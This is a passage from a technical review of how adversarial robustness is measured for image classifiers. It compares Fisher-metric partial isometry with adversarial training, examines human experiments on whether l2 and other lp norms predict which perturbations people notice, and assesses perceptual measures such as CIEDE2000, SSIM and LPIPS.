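They use the Fisher metric on probabilities for the output. If each probability θᵢ changes by a small amount dθᵢ, the squared length of the change is the sum of dθᵢ²/θᵢ over all labels. With two labels, shifting 0.01 of probability from one to the other has length 0.02 when both start at 0.5, and length 0.10 when they start at 0.99 and 0.01. The metric gives more weight to changes in small probabilities.

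Let G be the matrix of this metric at the classifier's output f(x), and let J contain the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the pixel values. A small perturbation δ changes the output by about Jδ, whose squared length is

(Jδ)ᵀG(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀGJ)δ.

The matrix JᵀGJ therefore measures image perturbations by their effect on the classifier. Mathematicians call it the pullback of G. It is also the Fisher information matrix whose leading direction Zhao and colleagues used for their attack.

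Now let ρ be the Fisher distance from f(x) to the nearest output with a different top label. The label is safe while the output moves by less than ρ. For small perturbations, f is therefore ε-robust if

δᵀJᵀGJδ ≤ ρ² for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The Euclidean ball of radius ε must lie inside the pulled-back ball of radius ρ. This holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of JᵀGJ is at most ρ²/ε².

An MNIST classifier has ten probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely, and at most nine of the 784 eigenvalues are above zero. To first order, the other 775 directions have no effect on the output. Shi-Garrier and colleagues demand more than the condition requires: all nine eigenvalues should equal ρ²/ε², a stricter rule that worked better in their experiments. They factor G as PᵀP and write the rule as

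PJJᵀPᵀ = (ρ²/ε²) I.

A map that preserves all lengths is an isometry. This one preserves lengths, up to a constant factor, in only nine directions, which is why they call it a partial isometry. Training rarely produces it by accident, so they add a penalty to the loss,

α = (1/m²) ‖PJJᵀPᵀ − (ρ²/ε²) I‖,

with m = 9 for ten labels and the root of the summed squared entries as the matrix norm.

The penalty encourages robustness but does not guarantee it, because the derivation holds only for small perturbations and a trained network meets the rule only approximately. The method also replaces ρ with a larger distance, the one from f(x) to the output that gives all labels equal probability. For a fully confident classifier with ten labels, that distance is 2.50, while the nearest change of label is 1.57 away. Even if the first-order approximation were perfect, a network that met the rule exactly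 for ε = 5.6, the radius in the MNIST experiment, would therefore be safe only up to a radius of about 3.5.

The method doesn't require the identity matrix either. If the human metric matrix M were known, the rule would become PJM⁻¹JᵀPᵀ = (ρ²/ε²) I, and the rest of the method would stay the same.

### Does the method beat adversarial training?

Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered pictures. The abstract by Shi-Garrier and colleagues states that partial isometry is more robust than adversarial training for large perturbations. Their tables give these accuracies, in per cent:

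| Test | No defence | Partial isometry | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, AutoAttack, l2 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 73.3 |
| MNIST, AutoAttack, l∞ | 10.4 | 22.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 92.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 4/255 | 2.5 | 40.2 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | 0.5 | 39.7 | 66.6 |

AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks that researchers use as a common test. Adversarial training does best in every row with an attack, by 27 to 73 percentage points, but partial isometry beats the study's other defences that don't use adversarial training, such as defensive distillation. The CIFAR-10 attacks were weaker than usual because the attacker prepared them on a different network, without access to the defended network's weights. For MNIST, the paper lists a radius of 0.15 for l2 and 1.5 for l∞. These look swapped, since an l∞ radius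 of 1.5 would let an attacker replace the whole picture.

The only evidence for the abstract's claim about large perturbations is a graph of MNIST accuracy under a PGD attack in l∞, and it doesn't support the claim. Accuracy falls to 50% at a radius of 0.325 for adversarial training and at 0.4 for partial isometry. The attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.4, and only if every step went in the same direction. Near that radius the attack is probably too weak to show how robust either network is. The adversarially trained network had also been trained only on l∞ perturbations of up to 0.2, and partial isometry is more accurate only at radii above about 0.3. The graph also counts only pictures that each network labelled correctly before the attack, which were 94.0% of the test set for partial isometry and 98.8% for adversarial training.

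Still, Shi-Garrier and colleagues reasonably object that adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of attack at one radius and provides no guarantees. They report that an adversarially trained network lost accuracy under Gaussian noise faster than an undefended one.

### The objection that image space is not flat

Tron and colleagues argue that a Euclidean input space is the wrong setting for studying robustness. Real pictures fill only a tiny part of image space, and researchers commonly assume that these pictures lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Such a surface is generally curved, as are the regions where a network's output stays constant, so Tron and colleagues consider Riemannian geometry more appropriate for measuring distance and sensitivity.

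Tron and colleagues use this in an attack. The method of Zhao and colleagues moves the picture in a straight line along the leading eigenvector of the pulled-back matrix. But the matrix changes as the picture moves, so the best direction changes too. Tron and colleagues use part of the budget on a first step, correct the direction for curvature, and then take a second step. On MNIST, their attack fooled the network more often than the one-step version at every budget they tried.

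The budget, however, is still a Euclidean radius. Their result shows that a flat metric describes the classifier's response poorly. It does not show how well the metric describes what a viewer notices, and neither does the argument about curved data. Lengths along a surface in image space are measured with the Euclidean metric, and over short distances the length along the surface almost equals the straight-line distance. An attacker also does not need to stay on the surface, and a distance defined only along it cannot measure a perturbation that leaves it.

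The pulled-back metric cannot measure visibility either, because it depends on the classifier and not on the viewer. For the program that labels every picture "frog", JᵀGJ is zero everywhere, so the pulled-back distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one is zero.

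## Do experiments with people support a Euclidean threshold?

To find out whether the Euclidean metric describes what viewers miss, someone has to ask viewers. Sen and colleagues, whose survey found so little justification for the usual norms, ran such an experiment. They began by turning the common assumption into a hypothesis that data could refute. In its Euclidean version, every image x has a radius r(x) such that a typical observer

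- sees no difference between x and z if ‖z − x‖₂ < r(x), and
- notices the difference if ‖z − x‖₂ ≥ r(x).

The hypothesis lets the radius vary from image to image, while benchmarks use one radius for a whole dataset. But it is stricter than robustness research needs, because it requires the ball around x to contain every change that people miss and no change that they notice. If people notice nothing inside the ball, it is fair to ask a classifier to ignore those changes, even if the ball leaves out many other changes that people miss.

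An experimenter can test the full hypothesis without knowing r(x). The experimenter increases a perturbation in one direction until people just notice it, records its length, and does the same in another direction. If the hypothesis is true, the two lengths are equal.

### Raising a change until people notice it

Sen and colleagues used three ImageNet photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial examples: a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 by 299 pixels, so n = 268,203. They changed each photograph in ten directions. Two were noise patterns from attacks on a classifier, one from the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and one from PGD. Each of the other eight moved every value in a chosen set by the same number of levels, up if the value was below 128 and down otherwise, to keep it in range. The sets ranged from a single red value to the whole picture, and included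 scattered pixels, a small block, a large central square and the area around the animal's eyes.

The 68 participants, recruited online, worked on their own computers or tablets. Each trial started with the original photograph. Pressing an arrow key strengthened the change by one step, and participants submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They could step back to the original to check, and could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 levels. In four extra trials that tested attention, the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who submitted one of these before step 18 or after step 22, which left 42 people.

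For the macaw, the median l2 threshold on the 0–255 scale was about 1,049 for the PGD noise and 4,402 for the change to every value. These thresholds are 4.1 and 17.3 on the 0–1 scale, and correspond to RMS changes of 2.0 and 8.5 levels. If the two thresholds had the same distribution, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10¹⁵ experiments.

The medians for the panda, converted to l2, differ even more. The figure for attack noise comes from *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later paper by Sen, Zhu and colleagues on the same experiment.

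| Change to the panda | Values changed | Median threshold (levels per value) | l2 norm (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Noise from the one-step attack | nearly all | about 4 | 8.1 |
| Every value | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 |

If Euclidean distance predicted which changes people notice, all five numbers in the last column would be the same. Because people notice a change to 96 scattered pixels at 31 levels, they should notice a change to the whole picture at 1.0 level, but they needed 9.5. The whole-picture change makes dark areas slightly lighter and light areas slightly darker, which lowers the contrast but adds no dots or grain to notice.

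### No other exponent fits either

People may follow some lp norm other than l2, and Sen and colleagues found a way to test all lp norms at once. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its lp norm is a · s^(1/p). If people notice perturbations above a fixed lp norm, two such perturbations that change equally many values must become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is.

In the cat picture, Sen and colleagues compared changes to 288 red values scattered over the picture with changes to 288 red values around the eyes. The median threshold was 62 levels for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes. If the thresholds had the same distribution, the chance of such a difference would be about one in 100,000. No lp norm can account for the difference, because they all ignore where in the picture a change falls. Viewers look at the eyes, as the researchers had expected.

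Colour matters in a similar way. The changes in the first two rows of the panda table both affect 288 values, but people noticed the change at 31 levels when it affected all three colours of a pixel and at 57.5 when it affected only red. The attack noise and the whole-picture change in the last two rows both move practically every value by the same amount, so at equal amplitude they have nearly the same size in every lp norm. But people noticed the noise at less than half the amplitude at which they noticed the whole-picture change.

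The typical participant noticed a change to the central square of the panda picture at 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Extending a six-level change from the square to the whole picture can therefore hide it, even though the added changes increase its norm for every finite p. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

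They also asked which norm comes closest. For each norm, they divided the size of every just-noticeable change by the size of the photograph, then calculated the standard deviation across all participants and directions. It was smallest at p = 3. But the standard deviation measures absolute spread, so a norm does well if it makes all the just-noticeable changes small compared with the photograph, even if one threshold is ten times another.

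The later paper avoids this problem by dividing the largest threshold among the ten directions by the smallest. A correct measure would give a ratio of 1. The paper's first set of ratios uses medians and leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the hardest changes look easier to see than they were. Its second set counts the people who gave up as having very high thresholds and uses the first quartile, the value that a quarter of the participants' thresholds were at or below.

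| Largest ÷ smallest threshold | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, medians | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| l3, medians | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| l∞, medians | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| l2, first quartiles | 163 | 46 | 61 |
| l3, first quartiles | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| l∞, first quartiles | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The l3 norm does best on the macaw and the cat, and l∞ does best on the panda. The l2 norm does worst on every image. No single exponent fits the panda thresholds. Comparing the threshold for 96 scattered pixels with that for the central square gives p = 2.8, while comparing it with that for the whole picture gives p = 5.8.

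Sen and colleagues list as limits the small number of photographs and that participants always saw the original first, which a real inspector may never see. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as "just noticeably different", so a cautious person would produce higher thresholds than a bold one with the same eyesight. A two-alternative forced-choice task would have avoided this but required many more trials. The experiment also didn't control the screens or the viewing distance. The absolute thresholds are therefore rough. The comparisons between directions are much more reliable, because the same people made all the settings on the same screens, and caution or a dim display would not make scattered pixels harder to see than pixels around the eyes.

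### Alike to people, far apart in l2

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already divided the usual assumption into two claims, either of which could be false while the other is true. The first is that closeness in l2 is necessary for two images to look similar, meaning that all similar-looking pairs are close. The second is that closeness is sufficient, meaning that all close pairs look similar.

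Their evidence against necessity consists of two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A classifier mistook the rotated dog for a cat and the rotated horse for a truck. Each picture still obviously shows the same animal, but its l2 distance from the original is at least 15.8. That is an RMS change of 73 levels, and more than a quarter of the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ. The distance is large because the l2 norm compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, and after a shift almost every position holds a different part of the picture.

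Sharif and colleagues judged these pairs by eye and ran no test. The pairs refute the looser claim, that a large l2 distance means a different-looking picture. Someone who saw only the rotated dog would have no reason to think it had been altered. The pairs do not refute the strict claim that people cannot tell the images apart, because someone who switched back and forth between the dog and its rotated copy would see it move.

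The experiment with the panda, macaw and cat also bears on necessity in the strict sense. The typical participant did not notice a change to a small block at the centre of the cat until all the values in the block had changed by 35 levels. The classifier, Inception V3, started to label the picture "lynx" at 20 levels. An attacker could therefore use any change between 20 and 35 levels without the typical participant noticing, although the usual l∞ limit of 8 levels excludes all of these pictures. Their l2 distances from the original are between 1.3 and 2.3, so a defender who had tested the classifier only up to an l2 radius of 1 would have missed them too.

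### Close in l2, different to people

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments, one each for l0, l2 and l∞, with a total of 399 participants. Each participant saw 25 single images and chose the best of ten labels for each. Sharif and colleagues used this task instead of asking whether two images looked similar because people can understand that question in many ways. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had built to mislead both people and the classifier. If the groups gave different labels, the images could not have looked the same.

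The l2 experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and 99 participants. Every altered picture was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. There were two kinds of altered picture, which differed only in where the attack began. Both attacks started from a distorted picture at distance 6, but one starting picture had a high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other had a low one. The SSIM score compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches.

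| Experiment | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4.9% of pixels (attack), 4.5% (misleading) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. In l2, the difference between 93% and 89% was not statistically significant, but the fall to 57% was. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.3 for the unaltered pictures, 4.4 for the ordinary attack and 3.0 for the misleading pictures. Two perturbations with the same Euclidean length thus had very different effects on people depending on their direction, as the eigen-distortions had shown for visibility.

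The l0 result is the most extreme, because a member of the team edited those digits by hand. Changing about 35 of 784 pixels is enough to turn one digit into another, and people were confident in their wrong answers.

Defenders of the Euclidean ball can fairly object that the l2 experiment used a radius of 6, twelve times the common CIFAR-10 benchmark radius of 0.5. A radius of 6 corresponds to an RMS change of 27.6 levels, compared with 2.3 for the benchmark. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they had found no evidence in the literature for the largest l2 distance that people would miss. They took the 89% as a sign that 6 was a reasonable limit for attacks, but that figure shows only that people could still name what was in the picture. They concede that a smaller threshold might make it impossible to mislead people, though it might also stop some attacks on classifiers from working.

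### What is known at a radius of 0.5

Neither experiment tested CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 0.5. But people still named the misleading pictures correctly more than half the time at twelve times that distance, so a change of 0.5 should rarely alter the label they give an ordinary photograph.

Participants could change the red value of a single pixel by at most 128 levels, an l2 norm of 0.502. They reported a difference at or before that point in 49% of trials with one chosen pixel and 48% with another. So on a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, an l2 ball of radius about 0.5 already includes changes that people report seeing about half the time, while a change to the whole picture goes unnoticed up to a norm of 17 or more.

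Some of those reports may be mistaken, because a participant who expected a change might well have imagined one after fifty key presses. The attention checks caught people who reported changes that were not there, but only during the first 18 steps.

A single-pixel change should be easier to see in a CIFAR-10 picture, because one pixel covers a much larger part of it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which describes software for testing how people label altered images, enlarges every picture to 256 by 256 screen pixels without smoothing, so each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes an 8-by-8 square. That square is a little smaller than the 8-by-12 block on the cat, which people noticed at 35 levels. A radius of 0.5 allows all three color values of one CIFAR-10 pixel to change by 74 levels. People who compare the two pictures will probably see the square unless its surroundings are very busy.

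Changes spread over the whole picture are closer to the limit. The typical participant noticed PGD noise on the macaw at an RMS change of 2.0 levels, slightly less than the 2.3 that a radius of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose, since enlarging a small picture also makes the noise coarser, but it does not suggest that 0.5 is comfortably below what people can see. The evidence shows at most that changes within a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 almost always preserve the label.

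### User studies since 2025

Recent experiments with people mostly limit perturbations in l∞. The earlier inequality converts each limit into the largest l2 norm that it allows.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested 330 people on photographs of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels. Participants first saw examples of unaltered, slightly altered and strongly altered photographs. They then viewed 50 photographs one at a time and said whether each was altered. The 50 photographs showed ten birds in five versions each: the original and four attacked versions, with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

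| l∞ limit | Largest possible l2 norm | What participants detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | few alterations |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | few alterations |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | most alterations |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | over 80% of alterations |

A person who answered "altered" every time would detect 100%, so the 80% figure is weak evidence by itself. The rise in detection at higher limits is more convincing, because that habit would raise the rate equally at every limit. The paper concludes that attacks at 8/255, the usual limit, may be too easy to notice to count as successful. It adds that weaker attacks are more dangerous when a human operator is watching, since the operator could catch the strong ones.

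The participants had advantages that an unsuspecting viewer would lack. They knew that someone had altered many of the photographs, they had seen what the alterations looked like, and they saw each bird five times.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a perturbation to photographs of a face, meant to stop an image generator trained on them from learning to reproduce that face. The protection is useful only if the photographs still look normal. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs at each of three limits on the perturbation, with the original and altered photographs side by side. They were asked which one was altered, and could answer that the two were the same.

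| l∞ limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

The design does not quite support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that changes of up to 4/255 are visually indistinguishable in practice. They note that guessing among three answers would give 33%, but the photographs in every pair were different, so "the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who could see none of the changes and answered "the same" every time would score 0%. A score of 35% could therefore mean that people saw the change in about a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. In a task with only two choices, those people would guess on the remaining 65% and be right in 67.5% of all trials, which is below the usual JND of 75% but clearly above chance. The result at 8/255 could likewise correspond to 80% in a two-choice task. Including some pairs of identical photographs,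 or removing the third answer, would have shown whether people could see the changes.

Despite their different designs, the experiments roughly agree about attack noise. Participants detected most changes of 4 levels or more to the bird images, noticed the one-step attack on the panda at about 4, and had mixed results with faces between 4 and 8. An l2 radius of 3 on ImageNet allows an RMS change of 2.0 levels, so attack noise at that radius is probably hard to see on most photographs. But the same radius lets an attacker turn three pixels from black to white.

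Attacks with the same l∞ limit can also change images by different amounts. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares attacks on models that answer questions about images. For five attacks with a limit of 16/255, it reports average RMS changes from about 9 to nearly 16 levels. An upper limit converted from l∞ to l2 can therefore be well above the l2 size of the changes a particular attack makes.

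Some researchers have become more careful about calling image changes imperceptible. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a collection of 216,000 altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They limited the changes to 8, 16 or 32 levels on crops of 256 by 256 pixels, which allows l2 norms of up to 13.9, 27.8 and 55.6. Distortion, measured with SSIM and another image measure, was lowest at 8 levels. They don't call any of the perturbations imperceptible, because such measures support claims about measured distortion, not about what people can see. They describe the two larger limits as bounded worst cases.

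Of these experiments, only the one by Sharif and colleagues held the l2 norm fixed while comparing people's answers, and it tested how people labeled the images, not whether they could see the changes. Sen and colleagues measured visibility, then converted the thresholds to l2. A forced-choice test of visibility at the l2 radii that benchmarks use would be simple to run and would fill an obvious gap.

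### Choosing and reporting a radius

The right radius depends on what it should guarantee. If people only need to give the changed picture the same label, the evidence supports a fairly large radius for photographs, though 6 is too large for CIFAR-10. If people must see no difference, the radius has to be small enough that they can't see even the most visible change within it, which is often a small spot.

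That second aim requires a very small radius. If the radius on CIFAR-10 should allow no more than a 10-level change to all three values of one pixel, it has to be 10√3/255, or about 0.07. Spread evenly over the picture, this is 0.3 levels per value, less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store, so a classifier that passed the test would have resisted very little.

One remedy is to set two limits at once. With an l2 radius of 0.5 and an l∞ limit of 8/255, no value can change by more than 8 levels, and an attacker must change at least 254 of the 3,072 values to use the whole l2 radius. This removes the bright or dark spots. But Sharif and colleagues point out that combining conditions needs care. Requiring closeness in both norms still excludes any harmless change, such as a small rotation, that either norm excludes on its own.

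Another remedy is to set a separate radius for each picture, but Sharif and colleagues note that this would require either an automatic method for setting the radii or human feedback on every picture. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* uses no radius. Its attack repeatedly generates up to 20 candidates, discards those that the classifier still labels correctly, and asks a person to pick the ones that look closest to the original. About ten such questions were enough to find an adversarial example. In an experiment with 20 participants, people largely agreed about which candidates looked closest, and their choices could differ from a ranking by l1 distance. The method finds changes that look small compared with the alternatives, but it does not establish that people would fail to notice them.

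To interpret a radius, readers need the size of the pictures and the scale of the pixel values. The macaw's threshold for attack noise is 1,049 on one scale and 4.1 on another, and a reader who knows only that n = 268,203 cannot tell which scale a paper used. Giving the RMS change in levels next to the radius makes most mistakes about size or scale obvious.

Viewing conditions matter when a paper claims that changes are invisible. Sharif and colleagues showed each thumbnail at its original size and at two and four times that size. Sen and colleagues allowed tablets but not phones, because phone screens would have been too small. The software in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* shows every participant pictures of the same width in pixels. The visual angle can still vary, because it also depends on the screen and the viewer's distance from it, so a careful experimenter would report the screen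 and the distance.

That software offers ten labels and a button marked "Cannot tell". The button is there, according to the paper, because people who have to choose a label will sometimes be right by luck, so a score near the guessing rate would mix luck with recognition. This is sensible for a labeling task, as long as the experimenter remembers that cautious people will press the button more often. A forced choice between two pictures is still the better test of whether people can see a change.

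The choice of image changes to show people matters more than the design of the response buttons. If Sharif and colleagues had tested only ordinary attacks at an l2 distance of 6, the accuracy of 89% would have made the radius look safe. They found the failure by searching at the same distance for changes that would mislead people. A radius is meant to cover every perturbation inside it, so a human check should include the ones people are most likely to notice, such as a spot on a plain background, a change around the eyes, or a faint square with sharp edges.

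Finally, a paper can report accuracy at several radii and let readers choose the one they consider relevant. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* does this in l∞, and its results for a small CIFAR-10 network show that the better training method can depend on the radius. At 1/255, a variant of adversarial training called FAT classified 72.8% of attacked pictures correctly, against 68.3% for the standard version. At 8/255, FAT classified 23.0% correctly and the standard version 28.4%. A reader who cares about attacks that a human operator would miss should prefer FAT, but would have chosen the standard version from a table with only the usual limit of 8/255.

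## Do other measures of difference match human vision better?

No lp norm accounts for the thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured, so researchers have changed other parts of the calculation. Some convert pixel values into coordinates closer to perceived colour before subtracting one image from the other. Others compare small patches of the images, or the activity the images produce inside a neural network. A proposal from 2025 measures how far a change moves a picture towards another class. Most of these measures still use a Euclidean distance somewhere.

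### Colour distances

Equal changes in red, green and blue do not look equally large. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show this with a uniform green patch with pixel values (15, 240, 15). They add random noise of up to 15 levels to the green values of one copy, and the same noise to the blue values of another. Both copies are equally far from the original in every lp norm, but only the green noise is visible.

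Their alternative is CIEDE2000, an international standard formula whose weights come from large studies of human colour judgement. It describes a colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (roughly, how vivid it is) and its hue H. In simplified notation, the difference between two colours is

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ).

Without the last term, this would be a Euclidean distance with rescaled axes. The scales S and the factor R depend on the colours, so the same step can count for more in one part of colour space than in another. Zhao and colleagues get one number for a whole picture by taking the l2 norm of its pixels' ΔE values. For small changes, this is roughly the distance given by a metric matrix with a 3 by 3 block for each pixel and zeros elsewhere.

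They built attacks that minimise the total colour difference and tested them on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, aiming to make the classifier give each photograph a chosen wrong label. The best attack that minimised the l2 norm produced perturbations with an average l2 norm of 0.82 and a total colour difference of 112. The best attack that minimised colour difference had a larger l2 norm, 1.13, but a smaller colour difference, 57.

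That does not show that the second set is harder to see, because the colour attack minimises the same number used for the comparison, and Zhao and colleagues report no experiment with observers. Both sets may be invisible. Spread over 89,401 pixels, the totals amount to root-mean-square colour differences of 0.37 and 0.19 per pixel, and colour scientists often treat a difference of about 1 between two uniform patches as just noticeable. Zhao and colleagues expect the colour attack to bring little benefit when perturbations are small, and more when the attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer with high confidence, which takes a larger change. In their most demanding test of this kind, the colour differences per pixel were 0.80 for the l2 attack and 0.39 for the colour attack.

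Like the lp norms, CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its counterpart, so it does not account for noise being easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. To partly correct this, Zhao and colleagues multiply each pixel's colour difference by 1 − σ, where σ is the local variation in a 3 by 3 square, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This shifts their attack's changes into busy areas. Smooth, greyish areas remain a problem for both kinds of attack.

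### Comparing patches with SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and two colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the surroundings of a pixel into account from the start. It compares a small window of one picture with the same window of the other. Let μx and μy be the average values in the two windows, σx and σy their standard deviations, and σxy the covariance between them. The score is

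SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] · [(2σxy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second combines contrast and structure. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The score for a picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

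Three changes with the same RMS change of 0.03, or about eight levels, get very different scores:

| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Raise every value of a flat grey window (average 0.5) | 0.998 |
| Add random noise to the same flat window | 0.50 |
| Add random noise to a textured window (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.99 |

These scores fit the earlier evidence that people miss an even change more easily than noise, and miss noise more easily in texture. But on real data, SSIM has done no better than l2. For the BAPPS dataset, people looked at a reference picture and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked closer to the reference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that SSIM agreed with these choices 63.1% of the time and l2 63.2%. Sen and colleagues also found that neither SSIM nor distances between deep network features accounted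 for their participants' thresholds.

### LPIPS, a Euclidean distance between activations

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes the two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run a picture through the network and record the activations of several layers. At each position in the picture, a layer has one activation per channel, and each channel responds to a different feature.
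2. Rescale the activations at each position so that their l2 norm is 1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), so only the pattern of activations matters and not their overall strength.
3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and join everything into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance d(x, z) = ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂.

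The distance is still an l2 norm, but between activations instead of pixels. If J contains the derivatives of φ with respect to the pixel values, the metric matrix is JᵀJ. This closely resembles the pulled-back metric of Shi-Garrier and colleagues, except that the network used for measuring doesn't have to be the classifier under attack.

The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. With activations from AlexNet, LPIPS matched people's choices on BAPPS 69.8% of the time. On the 12,227 triples for which all five people made the same choice, it matched that choice 92.4% of the time, compared with 79.7% for l2 and 80.8% for SSIM.

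This is a clear improvement, but on a different task. In BAPPS, people judge which of two distortions is smaller, usually when both are visible, whereas robustness researchers need to know whether people can see a change at all.

### Does LPIPS predict what people notice?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with online participants. Each trial showed one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second. Participants then said whether the two pictures were the same or different. In most pairs, one picture was an attacked version of the other, but some pairs were identical. The study used seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet photographs.

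Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs "different". The results for l2 attacks are below, with RMS figures that assume the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

| l2 limit (0–255 scale) | l2 limit (0–1 scale) | RMS change in levels | Answers of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 1,200 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 2,400 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 51% |

The participants called identical pictures different only 4.1% of the time, so they were clearly cautious, and a change that drew 12% "different" answers may be easier to see than that figure suggests. Suppose that people answer "different" whenever a noisy internal signal exceeds a fixed level, and that the noise is Gaussian. Rates of 8%, 12% and 51% "different" would then correspond to about 59%, 65% and 89% correct in a forced choice between two pictures. The usual JND of 75% correct would correspond to about 22% "different".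 On this rough conversion, the threshold for l2 attack noise is between 4.7 and 9.4. The blank screen between the pictures probably made changes harder to notice than if the pictures had been side by side.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of its image pairs that people called different. When LPIPS used AlexNet activations, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for l2 or SSIM. Even an untrained AlexNet with random weights correlated better than l2. The l2 norm did badly partly because the attacks were so varied. Some added noise, while others shifted pixels, recoloured the picture or altered its JPEG coding. A slight shift or change of colour can produce a large l2 norm even when people barely notice it.

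The figure of 0.94 describes 21 averages, one for each attack at each strength, so it does not show that one LPIPS radius separates visible from invisible changes in a particular photograph. The study's data suggest that no single radius does. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks to stay within a given LPIPS distance. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other.

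### When the changes are all noise

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) obtained a more favourable result for l2. They made 360 adversarial images by attacking 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths each. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each original beside its altered version and rated the difference from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with fifteen measures of image fidelity and three lp norms.

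| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| l2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| l0 | 0.915 |
| l∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues state in their abstract that lp norms do not correlate with human judgement, but their table supports this only for l∞. Only MAD ranked the images better than l2. The l2 norm and PSNR tie in the ranking because each can be calculated from the other for pictures of one size. They scored differently on a second test, which measured linear correlation after fitting a curve (0.914 for l2, 0.962 for PSNR), but that difference comes more from the curve than from the measures.

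The two studies are compatible. All six attacks in Fezza and colleagues' study follow the classifier's gradient and add a kind of noise, ranging from invisible to severe. More noise looks worse, so any measure that grows with the amount of noise will rank such images well. The l2 norm fails when the changes differ in kind, as in the panda experiment and Laidlaw and colleagues' study.

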